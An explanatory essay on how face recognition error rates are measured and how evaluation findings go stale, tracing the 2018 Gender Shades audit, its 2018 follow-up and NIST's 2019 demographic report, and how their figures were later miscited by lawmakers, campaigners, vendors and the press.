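# How quickly evaluation findings about AI systems go stale and mislead policy: face recognition tests and frontier AI rules

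## How face recognition errors are measured, and how a finding goes stale

An evaluation of an AI system measures particular versions of software at a particular time. Lawmakers and commentators often keep citing the result for years, while developers replace the software. A finding is stale when it was right about the versions tested but no longer describes the systems people cite it about. Snapshot evaluations, which test certain versions at one date and have no built-in repeat, are especially likely to go stale. This now matters for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, because governments write rules around tests of them. Those tests have a much shorter history than face recognition tests.

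Face recognition software estimates from photographs whether two faces belong to the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police use it to search stored mugshots for a suspect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested such software for more than two decades. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that it does not share. NIST called the test series the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when it renamed it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Since 2017 it has regularly published error rates by sex, age, and race or region of birth, so anyone can check whether a finding from one year still holds a few years later.

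### From a photograph to a decision

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how a face recognition algorithm compares faces without any built-in notion of a particular person. A detector finds the face in the image. A feature extractor, typically a neural network, then converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that encodes the person's identity. The software compares two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system reports a match.

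The network learns to make useful templates from examples. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, developers train it by showing it pairs of photos and adjusting its parameters, which number in the tens of millions in most current public systems. They adjust the parameters to raise the score when both photos show the same person and to lower it when the photos show different people. After enough training, the network can produce templates for faces that were not in the training photos.

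The scores have no common scale. Some developers use a range from 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out, and a score is not the probability of a match. A threshold therefore applies only to one developer's algorithm, and often only to one version of it. An operator who installs an update but keeps the old threshold may unintentionally change the system's error rates.

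### Two errors and one threshold

A false positive occurs when a system matches photos of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two photos of the same person. Testers count both errors differently for one-to-one verification, which compares two photos, and one-to-many identification, which compares one photo against a database of enrolled people, called a gallery.

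| | One-to-one verification | One-to-many identification |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | False match rate: share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold | False positive identification rate: share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold |
| False negative | False non-match rate: share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold | False negative identification rate: share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold |

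Which error is more harmful depends on the use. When a phone produces a false negative, its owner has to try again. At a stadium with a watchlist, almost nobody who passes the camera is on the list, so the larger worry is false positives, which affect bystanders.

Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose a tester has 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000 different-person pairs. At a threshold of 0.50, 10 same-person pairs score too low to pass and 20 different-person pairs score high enough, so the false non-match rate is 1% and the false match rate is 2%. With the same software at a threshold of 0.60, 40 same-person pairs fail and only 2 different-person pairs pass, so the rates are 4% and 0.2%. An error rate is therefore of little use without the threshold or the rate of the opposite error. Testers usually fix one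 rate and report the other, for example the false non-match rate at the threshold where one different-person pair in a million passes. A comparison across years has to fix the same rate at the same value in each year.

Most systems apply one threshold to everyone because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photo. At that shared threshold, error rates can differ between groups defined by sex, age, race or region of birth. These differences are called demographic differentials. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.60 the false match rate is 0.1% among men and 1% among women. A researcher who sets a separate threshold for each group, so that both rates are 0.1%, will report no gap in false matches. The false negative rate reported for women will also come from a threshold that the real system does not apply to them. Grother and colleagues found this mistake in most academic studies.

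The false match rate also depends on how testers pair different people. If they pair people at random, many pairs will be easy, such as an old man and a young woman, whom any algorithm can tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which the same commercial algorithm had a false match rate about a hundred times higher when people were paired with others of the same age, sex and race than when they were paired at random. Two published false match rates for the same software can therefore differ that much because of the pairing alone.

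### Searching a whole database

A search is harder than a single comparison because the software has to reject everyone in the gallery who is not the person in the photo. Take someone who is not in a gallery of N people. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all N avoid one is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is what remains:

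false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N

When the result is small, it is approximately N × the false match rate. NIST gives the example of a casino with a watchlist of 500 known cheats and an algorithm set to a false match rate of one in a million. Each search of an innocent visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of raising an alarm. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino should expect about five false alarms.

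The gap between groups in a search test also depends on who is in the gallery, so a measured gap describes one algorithm with one gallery. In another of NIST's toy examples, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Women falsely match other women at a rate of 1 in 100,000, men falsely match other men at 1 in 10 million, and nobody matches across the sexes. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has an 18% chance of a false positive (the shortcut gives 20%), and a search for a man who is not in it has a 0.8% chance. The gap between women and men is a hundredfold in single comparisons but about 23-fold in this gallery, and it would be wider than that with equal numbers of each sex.

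The formula fails for some products. Most search algorithms run N comparisons and sort the scores, but a significant minority do not, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Some adjust each score based on the other scores from the same search. Others index the templates so they can skip most comparisons. With certain algorithms, the false positive identification rate stays flat as the gallery grows, and the differences between groups also shrink. Testers can't use one-to-one results to predict how such an algorithm will behave, so they have to run actual searches.

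Police investigations often use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the person is in the gallery. Every search for an absent person returns false candidates, so the false positive identification rate is 100% for every group, and the outcome depends on the human reviewers who check the list.

### Gaps between groups, and how fast errors fall

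Suppose the error rate falls from 4% to 2% in one group and from 2% to 1% in another. The absolute gap, the difference between the two rates, halves from two percentage points to one, while the relative gap, their ratio, stays at 2. An earlier finding that the first group has twice the error rate of the second would still be right, but a finding that the software fails 4% of the first group would now overstate the rate by a factor of two. Whether a finding has expired can thus depend on which measure it reported.

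The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), provides for both absolute gaps and ratios between groups' error rates, but both can mislead. An absolute gap can never exceed the higher of the two error rates, so it has to shrink as errors approach zero, even if one group still gets nearly all of them. Ratios can instead become large when errors are rare. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, note that a ratio has no upper limit and is undefined when one group has no errors. With a very good algorithm, a ratio of 3 may rest on three errors against one. The same problem arises with death and disease rates in public health. According to WHO's *Interpreting summary measures of health inequality*, ratios tend to be larger where the overall level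 of an indicator is low, while differences tend to be small at both very low and very high levels, though there are exceptions.

For more than two groups, the standard divides the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, and NIST uses this measure in its online tables. It gives smaller numbers than dividing the highest rate by the lowest. For rates of 4% and 2%, the geometric mean is about 2.8%, so the measure is about 1.4, while the simple ratio is 2. A reader who compares a figure from one method with a figure from the other could mistake the difference for an improvement.

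To say how fast a finding ages, one needs a rate of change. A convenient one is the halving time, the time in which a measured error rate falls by half. If t is the time between two measurements, then

halving time = t × ln 2 / ln(old error / new error)

An error rate that falls from 8% to 1% in six years has halved three times, so its halving time is two years. For a fall from 3% to 1% in four years, the halving time is 4 × ln 2 / ln 3, or about two and a half years. The Federation of American Scientists puts the halving time at roughly two years in some evaluations of controlled, cooperative use. At that pace, a six-year-old error rate is eight times the current one.

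The formula assumes that the error rate falls by a steady proportion over time, and it needs two measurements on comparable photos with the opposite error held at the same rate. It can also be misleading when the error rate is close to its minimum, because some apparent errors are mistakes in the test data, such as one person filed under two identities, and better software will not remove those.

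Error rates for two groups may also fall at different speeds. If one group's rate starts at 4% and halves every two years, and the other's starts at 2% and halves every year, then after four years the rates are 1% and 0.125%. The absolute gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 0.875, but the ratio has risen from 2 to 8, so it would be accurate to say either that the gap is closing or that it is widening.

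### Four ways a finding stops applying

When NIST announced its 2019 results, it said that how accurately software identifies people of different groups depends on the algorithm, the application and the data that go into it. A finding can therefore stop applying in four ways: newer versions perform differently, the system in use is not the one tested, the conditions or threshold of use differ, or someone applies the finding to another task. Only the first is ageing in the strict sense. Repeating the benchmark with newer versions corrects for it but does little about the other three.

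Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that when the things social scientists study change quickly, as politics on the internet does, "knowledge decay" can become a large source of error. He treats validity over time as a separate question. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives an example in which four algorithms compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one would have needed a threshold so low that it also accepted nearly half of all different-person pairs. Those from 2024 and 2025 matched the photographs with scores that fewer than one in two million different-person pairs reach. A claim that software could not match this pair was correct in 2014 but is now wrong about leading products. When software improves, as it did here, old findings make current versions look worse than they are.

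The opposite error occurs when an agency keeps using an old algorithm after better ones exist. The old finding may still describe that agency's system accurately, while the new benchmark score misleads. Grother lists these legacy algorithms as a risk and recommends regular upgrades, with contracts that allow for them. Test results can also fail to match the system in use even without any delay, because developers send NIST prototypes that may not be the products they sell. Grother and colleagues therefore told system owners to know their own algorithm, and ideally to measure it on their own images.

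Conditions of use can differ from those of the test even on the day the results come out. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other image qualities within which face recognition should work. Outside that range, misses become more common, and false matches can too. For example, tiny images of different people may get high similarity scores. In 2020 police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after a face recognition system proposed him as a match for a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. Even a recent error rate measured on passport-style portraits is almost useless for judging how reliable a search like that is.

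Critics have faulted NIST's images as too ideal to represent real deployments. NIST concedes that it does not hold photographs with every kind of defect, and agrees that poor photos raise false negatives. It answers that large differences in false positives between groups appear even with good portraits, so bad photography cannot be their only cause. Poor images can widen or narrow those differences depending on the algorithm, and researchers don't yet fully understand this effect. NIST's answer supports the finding that the differences exist, but it doesn't establish how large they are on a street camera.

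People also apply findings to tasks that nobody tested. One-to-one results do not establish how a search algorithm behaves, and neither kind of result measures how well a human reviewer picks a face from a list of 50 candidates. The best-known case involves software that guesses a person's sex from a single photo. Grother and colleagues complained that people widely cited two studies of such software as evidence about face recognition. Face recognition compares two photos and uses a different mechanism, so newer tests of the sex-guessing software would not have made those citations right.

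## The 2018 Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

Gender Shades, the best-known study of software that guesses a person's sex, began when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran her profile picture through several online demonstrations of face analysis. She recalls on an MIT Media Lab question-and-answer page that two found no face and two labelled her male. She wanted to know whether her own features had caused this or whether a larger group of people would get similar results.

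Existing test sets were poorly suited to answering that. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two of them in *Gender Shades* (2018) and found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of the other. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of the first, a US government benchmark. The researchers therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards the lighter or darker end of the range of skin colour.

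A dermatologist gave each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This coarse split reduces the effect of labels that are one step off, a real risk when judging skin from a photo. The researchers labelled gender from names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance. The resulting groups had roughly 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

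In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through three commercial services that developers could build into their own applications. Microsoft and IBM sold two of them, and the Chinese company Megvii sold the third, Face++. Each service labeled each face male or female. The table gives the share of each group that was mislabeled.

| Product, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
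|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The "34%" figure that people still quote comes from IBM's results. It refers either to the error rate for darker-skinned women or to the gap of 34.4 percentage points between that rate and the rate for lighter-skinned men. IBM's product mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. The ratio between the two rates is above 100, but it depends on that one error, so the absolute gap is the safer number to use here.

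Photo quality might have explained the differences in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and both skin groups were present. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++, close to the full results. The South African set had only 91 lighter-skinned people, but the pattern is hard to attribute to bad photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru were also cautious about treating skin colour itself as the cause, because darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

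Gender Shades tested whether software could classify a face as male or female, not whether it could recognize whose face it was. With two possible labels, a coin toss is wrong half the time, so an error rate of 34.7% means that IBM's software did only somewhat better than chance on darker-skinned women. It doesn't mean that the software would mistake one woman for another a third of the time. A product could get a woman's sex wrong in two photos and still correctly match them as the same person. Buolamwini and Gebru left verification and identification to future work, but people have misread the audit as a test of face recognition since it became public. The paper's introduction dwells on police face recognition and the danger of false accusation, and *The New York Times* broke the story on 9 February 2018 under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy".

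### How long the figures lasted

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to all three companies on 19 December 2017, before it was public, with the company names removed. Each company released a new version of its system within about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same portraits on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, which the first audit had not named.

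| Product | New version released | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 23 February 2018 | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 26 June 2018 | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 27 June 2018 | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | not applicable | not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not applicable | not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |

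The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. It was still the highest of any group at all five companies tested.

IBM's original figures thus described the product on sale for about nine months after testing ended, and those for Microsoft and Face++ did so for about thirteen. Much of that time passed before the public could read them. After the *Times* story, IBM's figures stayed current for two weeks, until the day before Buolamwini presented them at a conference, and the other two sets stayed current for four and a half months. These are upper limits, because a company can change an online service without announcing it.

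Applying the halving-time formula to the two tests gives about 15 months for IBM, five for Face++ and four for Microsoft. Projecting these forward would be a mistake, because each company had announced a single large update.

Even the new error rates depended on which answers the tester counted. The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) reported IBM's statement that it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold. IBM had rebuilt the benchmark and measured an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, but it counted only answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label the software scored as more likely and got 17.0%, about half the old rate. A developer who used every answer would have seen an error rate close to 17%.

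In late 2018, the claim that a leading product mislabelled about a third of darker-skinned women was true of Amazon's product but not of those from the three companies tested in the first audit. Shareholders who asked Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police had cited Gender Shades, although that audit did not include Amazon.

### Why the products changed so quickly

Raji and Buolamwini credit public naming for the updates. Companies that saw their rivals on the same list had a commercial reason to act. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is decent evidence that the audit influenced the timing. But IBM released its new version only two weeks after the publicity, so it had probably started work when it received the paper in December. It may have been responding to a private warning or to the knowledge that publication was coming,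 and the dates don't show which.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge. The companies were also not assigned to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large vendors with public demonstrations, while Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after its sales to police became known and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the audit. Kairos does not fit well with the theory that public attention is enough to make companies fix their products. Its chief executive had embraced the findings, yet its product still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women, though the company may have needed more time or money.

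A second explanation is that the fault was easy to repair. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, Microsoft expanded its training and test data, collected more varied photos, and improved the classifier. The company claimed that errors had fallen by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin. IBM also stressed data and announced two new collections of faces for researchers, one of more than a million images and one of 36,000 with equal numbers by ethnicity, gender and age. If the training sets resembled the test sets Buolamwini and Gebru examined, adding darker-skinned women would have been the natural first step. But Microsoft changed several things at once and neither company published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. This explanation is also compatible with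 the effect of public naming, since a company may need a push to make even an easy repair.

The companies may have improved on this test more than on faces in general, a concern that Raji and Buolamwini raise themselves, calling for a test on a separate balanced set. Buolamwini and Gebru hadn't shared the benchmark, but their paper described it well enough for others to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM did so. Raji and Buolamwini also dropped any photo in which a product found no face, so a product could have scored better by failing to detect difficult faces. This is a practical concern because two demonstrations had failed to detect Buolamwini's own face.

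Because the photos and the counting rule stayed the same, the follow-up is good evidence that the three products changed on this task. It is much weaker evidence of why they changed. The products improved most on the group the audit had singled out, which fits the idea that the audit guided the companies' work, but that group also had the most room for improvement. I would want at least a 2017 score for Amazon and Kairos and a second set of portraits before estimating the effect of naming companies in an audit.

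### How people used the figure in 2025 and 2026

Citations of the audit can go wrong by treating old data as current or by applying it to the wrong task. *Facial Recognition Bias*, published on 5 September 2026 by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, does both. It warns that a recognition system can be 99% accurate overall and still be wrong "34% of the time" for one group. The 34% figure matches the 2017 result for guessing gender, but the 99% figure doesn't match anything in the audit, where the best product guessed gender correctly for 93.7% of all faces.

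An opinion article from the same month, *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), is more carefully worded. It discusses Mobile Fortify, an app US immigration agents use to scan people's faces and search government databases. The article cites Gender Shades for the statement that face recognition has "historically" been less accurate for darker-skinned faces. "Historically" indicates that the evidence is old, but Gender Shades tested gender classification, not face recognition. The article also says in the present tense that these technologies perform less reliably on Black migrants, a claim that needed support from a recent recognition test.

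Lawmakers worried about the same app had a better source. Democratic senators wrote to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in September 2025 (*Democratic Senators Letter to ICE about Mobile Fortify*, 2025) and again in November, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025). MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Demand ICE Halt Use of Facial Recognition App* reports their objections alongside NIST's finding that false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black people as for white people. NIST's finding covers the right task, but its data date from 2019.

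*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), dated 4 May, from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, clearly distinguishes software that estimates sex or age from software that identifies people. It then repeats a 2021 statement by another congressional agency that NIST found recognition usually works better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. That statement is nominally about the right task, but its data are old. NIST's 2019 photographs came with records of sex, age, and race or country of birth, but not skin tone. Lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women are the groups at the two extremes of IBM's results in Gender Shades. The other agency may only have been paraphrasing race as skin colour, but the wording makes it easy to mistake one study for the other.

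A news story can mislead readers even when it correctly identifies the task that was tested. In a 2024 story for the New York channel Spectrum News NY1, Finley correctly gave 34.7% as an error rate for determining gender, but the story was about bills to restrict face recognition in the city, and the number was seven years old.

A more relevant comparison comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested face matching used by its own agencies. In tests of border technology, matching succeeded for 98% of volunteers with darker skin and more than 99% of those with lighter skin, according to MeriTalk. A gap remains, but a failure rate of about 2% is far below 34%. These figures measure missed matches among volunteers, not how often an agent's scan of a stranger in the street produces a false match, which could get the wrong person detained.

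Although the 2017 numbers are old, some products may not have improved since then. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* describes a 2025 study of face detectors in widely used open-source packages. The detectors failed to find a face in 24.34% of cases for people with the darkest skin and 0.28% for those with the lightest. Detection is a third task, so this result can't show that the 34% figure still holds either. But it shows that developers can carry an old failure into a new system by reusing old parts.

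### The complaint from NIST and the case for the audit

In 2019 Grother and colleagues complained that people were citing studies of software that guesses a person's sex as evidence against face recognition, and asked anyone reporting bias to name the kind of algorithm tested. On the day their report came out, Privacy SOS's *New federal government study confirms face surveillance isn't ready for primetime* said that recognition algorithms still had trouble "properly classifying" darker-skinned women, and credited Gender Shades with the original finding. In 2023 NIST split its programme into separate tests for face recognition and face analysis.

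The complaint is correct about the evidence, but it doesn't show that recognition software is fair. Grother and colleagues later found large demographic differentials in many recognition algorithms. Raji and Buolamwini warned that fixing gender classification doesn't show that a company has fixed anything else. Neither Microsoft's fall from 20.8% to 1.5% nor the 34.7% figure shows whether face recognition is fair, because both measure errors in gender classification.

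Defenders of the audit can also reply that its main point was Buolamwini and Gebru's request that companies report results for each group and work to close the gaps, rather than any particular error rate. In 2017 none of the three companies' documentation gave accuracy on existing gender benchmarks, either overall or by skin type. Their overall accuracy on the parliamentary portraits, between 87.9% and 93.7%, didn't show how badly they served one group. In *Study takes aim at biased AI facial-recognition technology* (2019), a University of Toronto release, Raji dismissed the excuse that AI is new by asking whether anyone would let a bridge builder cut corners on those grounds. That argument holds whether the error rate is 34% or 2%, because nobody can know the rate without testing.

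This reply is a persuasive case for testing, but it does not justify quoting the old rate as a current one. Lawmakers trying to prevent wrongful arrests need evidence about false matches and about what police do with them. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. It treats the way people use the software as a key part of the problem, and better scores on portraits would not fix that part.

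The audit is now hard to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software and that Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification. The League, which Buolamwini leads, has also stopped distributing the portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. It released the products' original answers instead, so researchers can recheck IBM's 34.7% error rate, but they can't update it because the product is gone.

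## NIST's 2019 report and the two ways it was read

Gender Shades had tested software that guesses a person's sex. NIST published the equivalent study of face recognition, Interagency Report 8280, on 19 December 2019. The report, by Grother and colleagues, is 81 pages long and has 17 annexes with more than 1,200 pages of charts. It was the first to measure how error rates in database searches differ between demographic groups, since earlier studies had covered only one-to-one comparisons, usually with a few algorithms. Within six weeks, some readers were citing it as proof that face recognition is racist and others as proof that it isn't.

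### What NIST tested

NIST tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and border photographs of arriving travellers. The first three collections mostly comply with formal portrait standards, but the border photographs don't because officers take them quickly and often in bad light.

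All four collections recorded sex and age, but only the mugshots recorded race. For the other three, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a proxy for race. They limited that analysis to 24 countries in seven regions with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable guide to ancestry. The results by country describe people born in Nigeria or Vietnam, for example, and only the mugshots give results for Black and Asian Americans.

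In each test, an algorithm applied the same threshold to everybody. For the mugshot test, the researchers set it so that one in 10,000 pairs of different white men matched, then ran three million comparisons for each of eight groups (two sexes and four race labels). So white men have a false match rate of 0.01% with every algorithm, and a group with ten times their rate has 0.1%. For the immigration portraits, the researchers compared 195 billion pairs of different people at a stricter threshold, calibrated on mugshots to match three such pairs in 100,000.

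### Large gaps in false positives, small ones in false negatives

The main result was that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The table shows the pattern for one-to-one comparisons.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | Highest for West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europe | In border pictures, highest for Africa and the Caribbean |
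| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; raised for Black and Asian people | Highest for Asian people and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times as high for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Highest for the oldest adults and youngest children | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

Grother and colleagues often used an algorithm from Imperial College London as their example and counted it among the more accurate ones. It wrongly matched about 5 in 100,000 pairs of Polish people of the same sex, and 240 in 100,000 such pairs of Vietnamese people. Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate on Somali faces. The Imperial algorithm wrongly matched nearly one in 20 pairs of middle-aged Somali women, about 650 times its rate for Polish women of the same age. The researchers wrote that, for someone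 guarding a door, a hundredfold increase is like replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

Age also had a large effect. At a threshold where the same algorithm matched one in 10,000 random pairs of visa photographs, it matched about one in 100 pairs of different children aged four or under.

Several algorithms from China did not have the usual higher false match rates for East Asian faces, and some had lower rates for them than for white faces. One of these, from the Shanghai company Yitu, also had much smaller gaps for West Africans. This is good evidence that face recognition can avoid large gaps. NIST didn't test whether training data explains these results. It is the obvious explanation, since Yitu had said in 2017 that it trained on roughly a billion photographs of Chinese nationals, but it doesn't fit every case. SenseTime, also Chinese, had raised rates for East Asians, and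 the few algorithms that NIST believed came from India and Bangladesh did no better on South Asian faces. Even Yitu's algorithm falsely matched American Indians about 25 times as often as white men.

False negatives depended more on the algorithm and the photograph. The best algorithms missed fewer than 0.5% of same-person pairs in the mugshots, while rates on the border pictures ranged from about 0.1% to more than 10%. Black people had the lowest rates in mugshots, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest at the border. The researchers saw dark-skinned faces underexposed against bright backgrounds in the border pictures, but they did not measure the lighting. They also cautioned that the mugshot result might reflect differences in the time between two photographs of the same person.

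NIST tested database searches using only mugshots of people aged 20 to 40, in galleries of 1 million to 1.6 million people balanced by sex or race. With many algorithms, the false positive identification rate was about ten times as high for Black women as for Black men. But the false positive gaps were "undetectable" in search algorithms from six developers: Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and RealNetworks. One of NEC's was, on many measures, the most accurate NIST had evaluated. An agency could therefore have both high accuracy and roughly equal false positive rates, at least on good mugshots.

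Grother and colleagues stated that they did not look for causes or relate errors to skin tone. They also did not use surveillance video or pictures from the internet, or test the people who review candidate lists. They declined to average results across algorithms, a step they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. An agency typically runs one algorithm, so an average may not describe any real system. They warned that any statement about face recognition as a whole "will not always be correct".

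### "Up to 100 times"

Many critics and reporters made such statements anyway. MIT Technology Review began its report by saying almost 200 algorithms performed worse on nonwhite faces. NIST tested roughly that many in total and found gaps in a majority of them, not all. Performance was also worse only for some types of error and some groups. In the mugshots, for instance, algorithms missed fewer matches for Black people than for white people.

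Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, said the systems were "even more unreliable and racially biased than we feared". Senator Ron Wyden said algorithms often carry "all the biases and failures of human employees". According to the news story *Facial-recognition systems misidentified people of color more often than white people*, lawmakers called on the Trump administration to reassess its plans to expand face recognition inside the country and along its borders.

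The false positive results for most algorithms support Thompson's word "biased." "Unreliable" is harder to defend, because the best algorithms made very few errors overall. The call to reassess the plans was reasonable, since a government that buys face recognition ought to know how its algorithm performs on different groups. Lawmakers could not learn from the report whether the government's chosen systems were among the good or the bad ones.

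The factor of 100 was also usually treated with too little care, partly because of NIST's own news release. It said that false positives in one-to-one matching were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and coverage of the US immigration app was still repeating that range years later. But the hundredfold differences that Grother and colleagues described were mainly between people born in different countries, such as those in East Africa and Eastern Europe. In the US mugshots, they put the increase for Black and Asian women at about tenfold. The upper part of the range fits American Indians better. The Imperial algorithm's false match rate was 47 times the white male rate for American Indian men and 68 times for American Indian women.

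The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published in February 2020, reports that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in the mugshots. A 1% rate is 100 times the 0.01% rate for white men, so hundredfold gaps between groups of Americans were rare, though they were common between countries.

Critics also tended to apply the "10 to 100" figure to police searches, although it comes from one-to-one comparisons. A false positive on a phone or at a border gate lets the wrong person through, while one in a search can lead to an innocent person being accused. NIST did find higher false positive rates for Black women in searches, but in its news release it did not apply the "10 to 100" figure to that finding, and it added that some algorithms did not have the problem.

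Privacy SOS, a privacy campaign blog, called the results a best case because NIST had used standardized photographs, and predicted that the disparities would be worse with surveillance footage. The border pictures give this some support for false negatives, but NIST had no surveillance footage on which to test false positives. The blog's other point was better supported. It noted that Amazon had not submitted its software, so the report contained no result for a company whose sales to police had been central to the public argument.

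VentureBeat made a simpler error in a later article that drew on NIST's mugshot data. It explained a false match rate of 0.0001 as one mistake per 1,000 comparisons, but the correct figure is one per 10,000. Readers who relied on that explanation would have overestimated the rate tenfold, the same factor as the gap NIST found for Black women.

### The best algorithms as proof

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, read the report the opposite way in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020). ITIF argued that NIST accepts software from anyone, including small research groups with nothing on the market, so a result for "the majority of algorithms" is little help in deciding what a government should buy. It said the best algorithms had "vanishingly small differences" between groups, and that governments should use only those.

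The first half of this argument is sound. Grother and colleagues themselves told users to know their algorithm, and they expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller differentials. The second half depends on which algorithms count as best. For searches, ITIF picked those that most often put the right person at the top of the list. This criterion measures false negatives and ignores false positives, where the large gaps were. ITIF then applied NIST's word "undetectable" to "the most accurate identification algorithms" in a heading. Only two of the ten algorithms it analysed, both from NEC, came from a developer that NIST had named as having undetectable gaps. NIST had used another of the ten, from the Russian company NtechLab, as its example of a visible gap.

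Much of the evidence that followed had the same weakness. ITIF reported that 17 leading one-to-one algorithms had false negative rates of at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men. These are real results, but false negatives in mugshots were the one area where Black people already had the lowest error rates. On false positives, ITIF reported that when the rate for white men was set at 0.01%, more than half of the 17 had rates of at most 0.03% for Black men, Asian men and white women. That comparison leaves out Black women, Asian women and American Indians, the groups with some of the largest gaps. The 17 included the Imperial algorithm, with its 68-fold gap for American Indian women. ITIF did mention another algorithm's 13-fold gap for American Indian women, and pointed out that it still meant barely more than one false match in 10,000.

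The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security products, used NIST's words more loosely. It quoted the report as saying that error rates were "absolutely low" and that any demographic differentials were "much smaller". Both phrases come from a passage on false negatives, and the second is from a comparison with the errors in Gender Shades. The association said elsewhere that false positives varied more between groups, but it did not tell readers that the quoted phrases didn't cover false positives.

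Its count of four algorithms above 1% has a similar problem. The count is a useful answer to people who spoke of hundredfold gaps, but it isn't good evidence that gaps were small, because an algorithm could falsely match Black women 90 times as often as white men and still stay under 1%. The association also stressed how low one algorithm's false match rates were, at 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. Those figures match the Imperial algorithm's in NIST's chart, where its rate for American Indian women was 0.68%.

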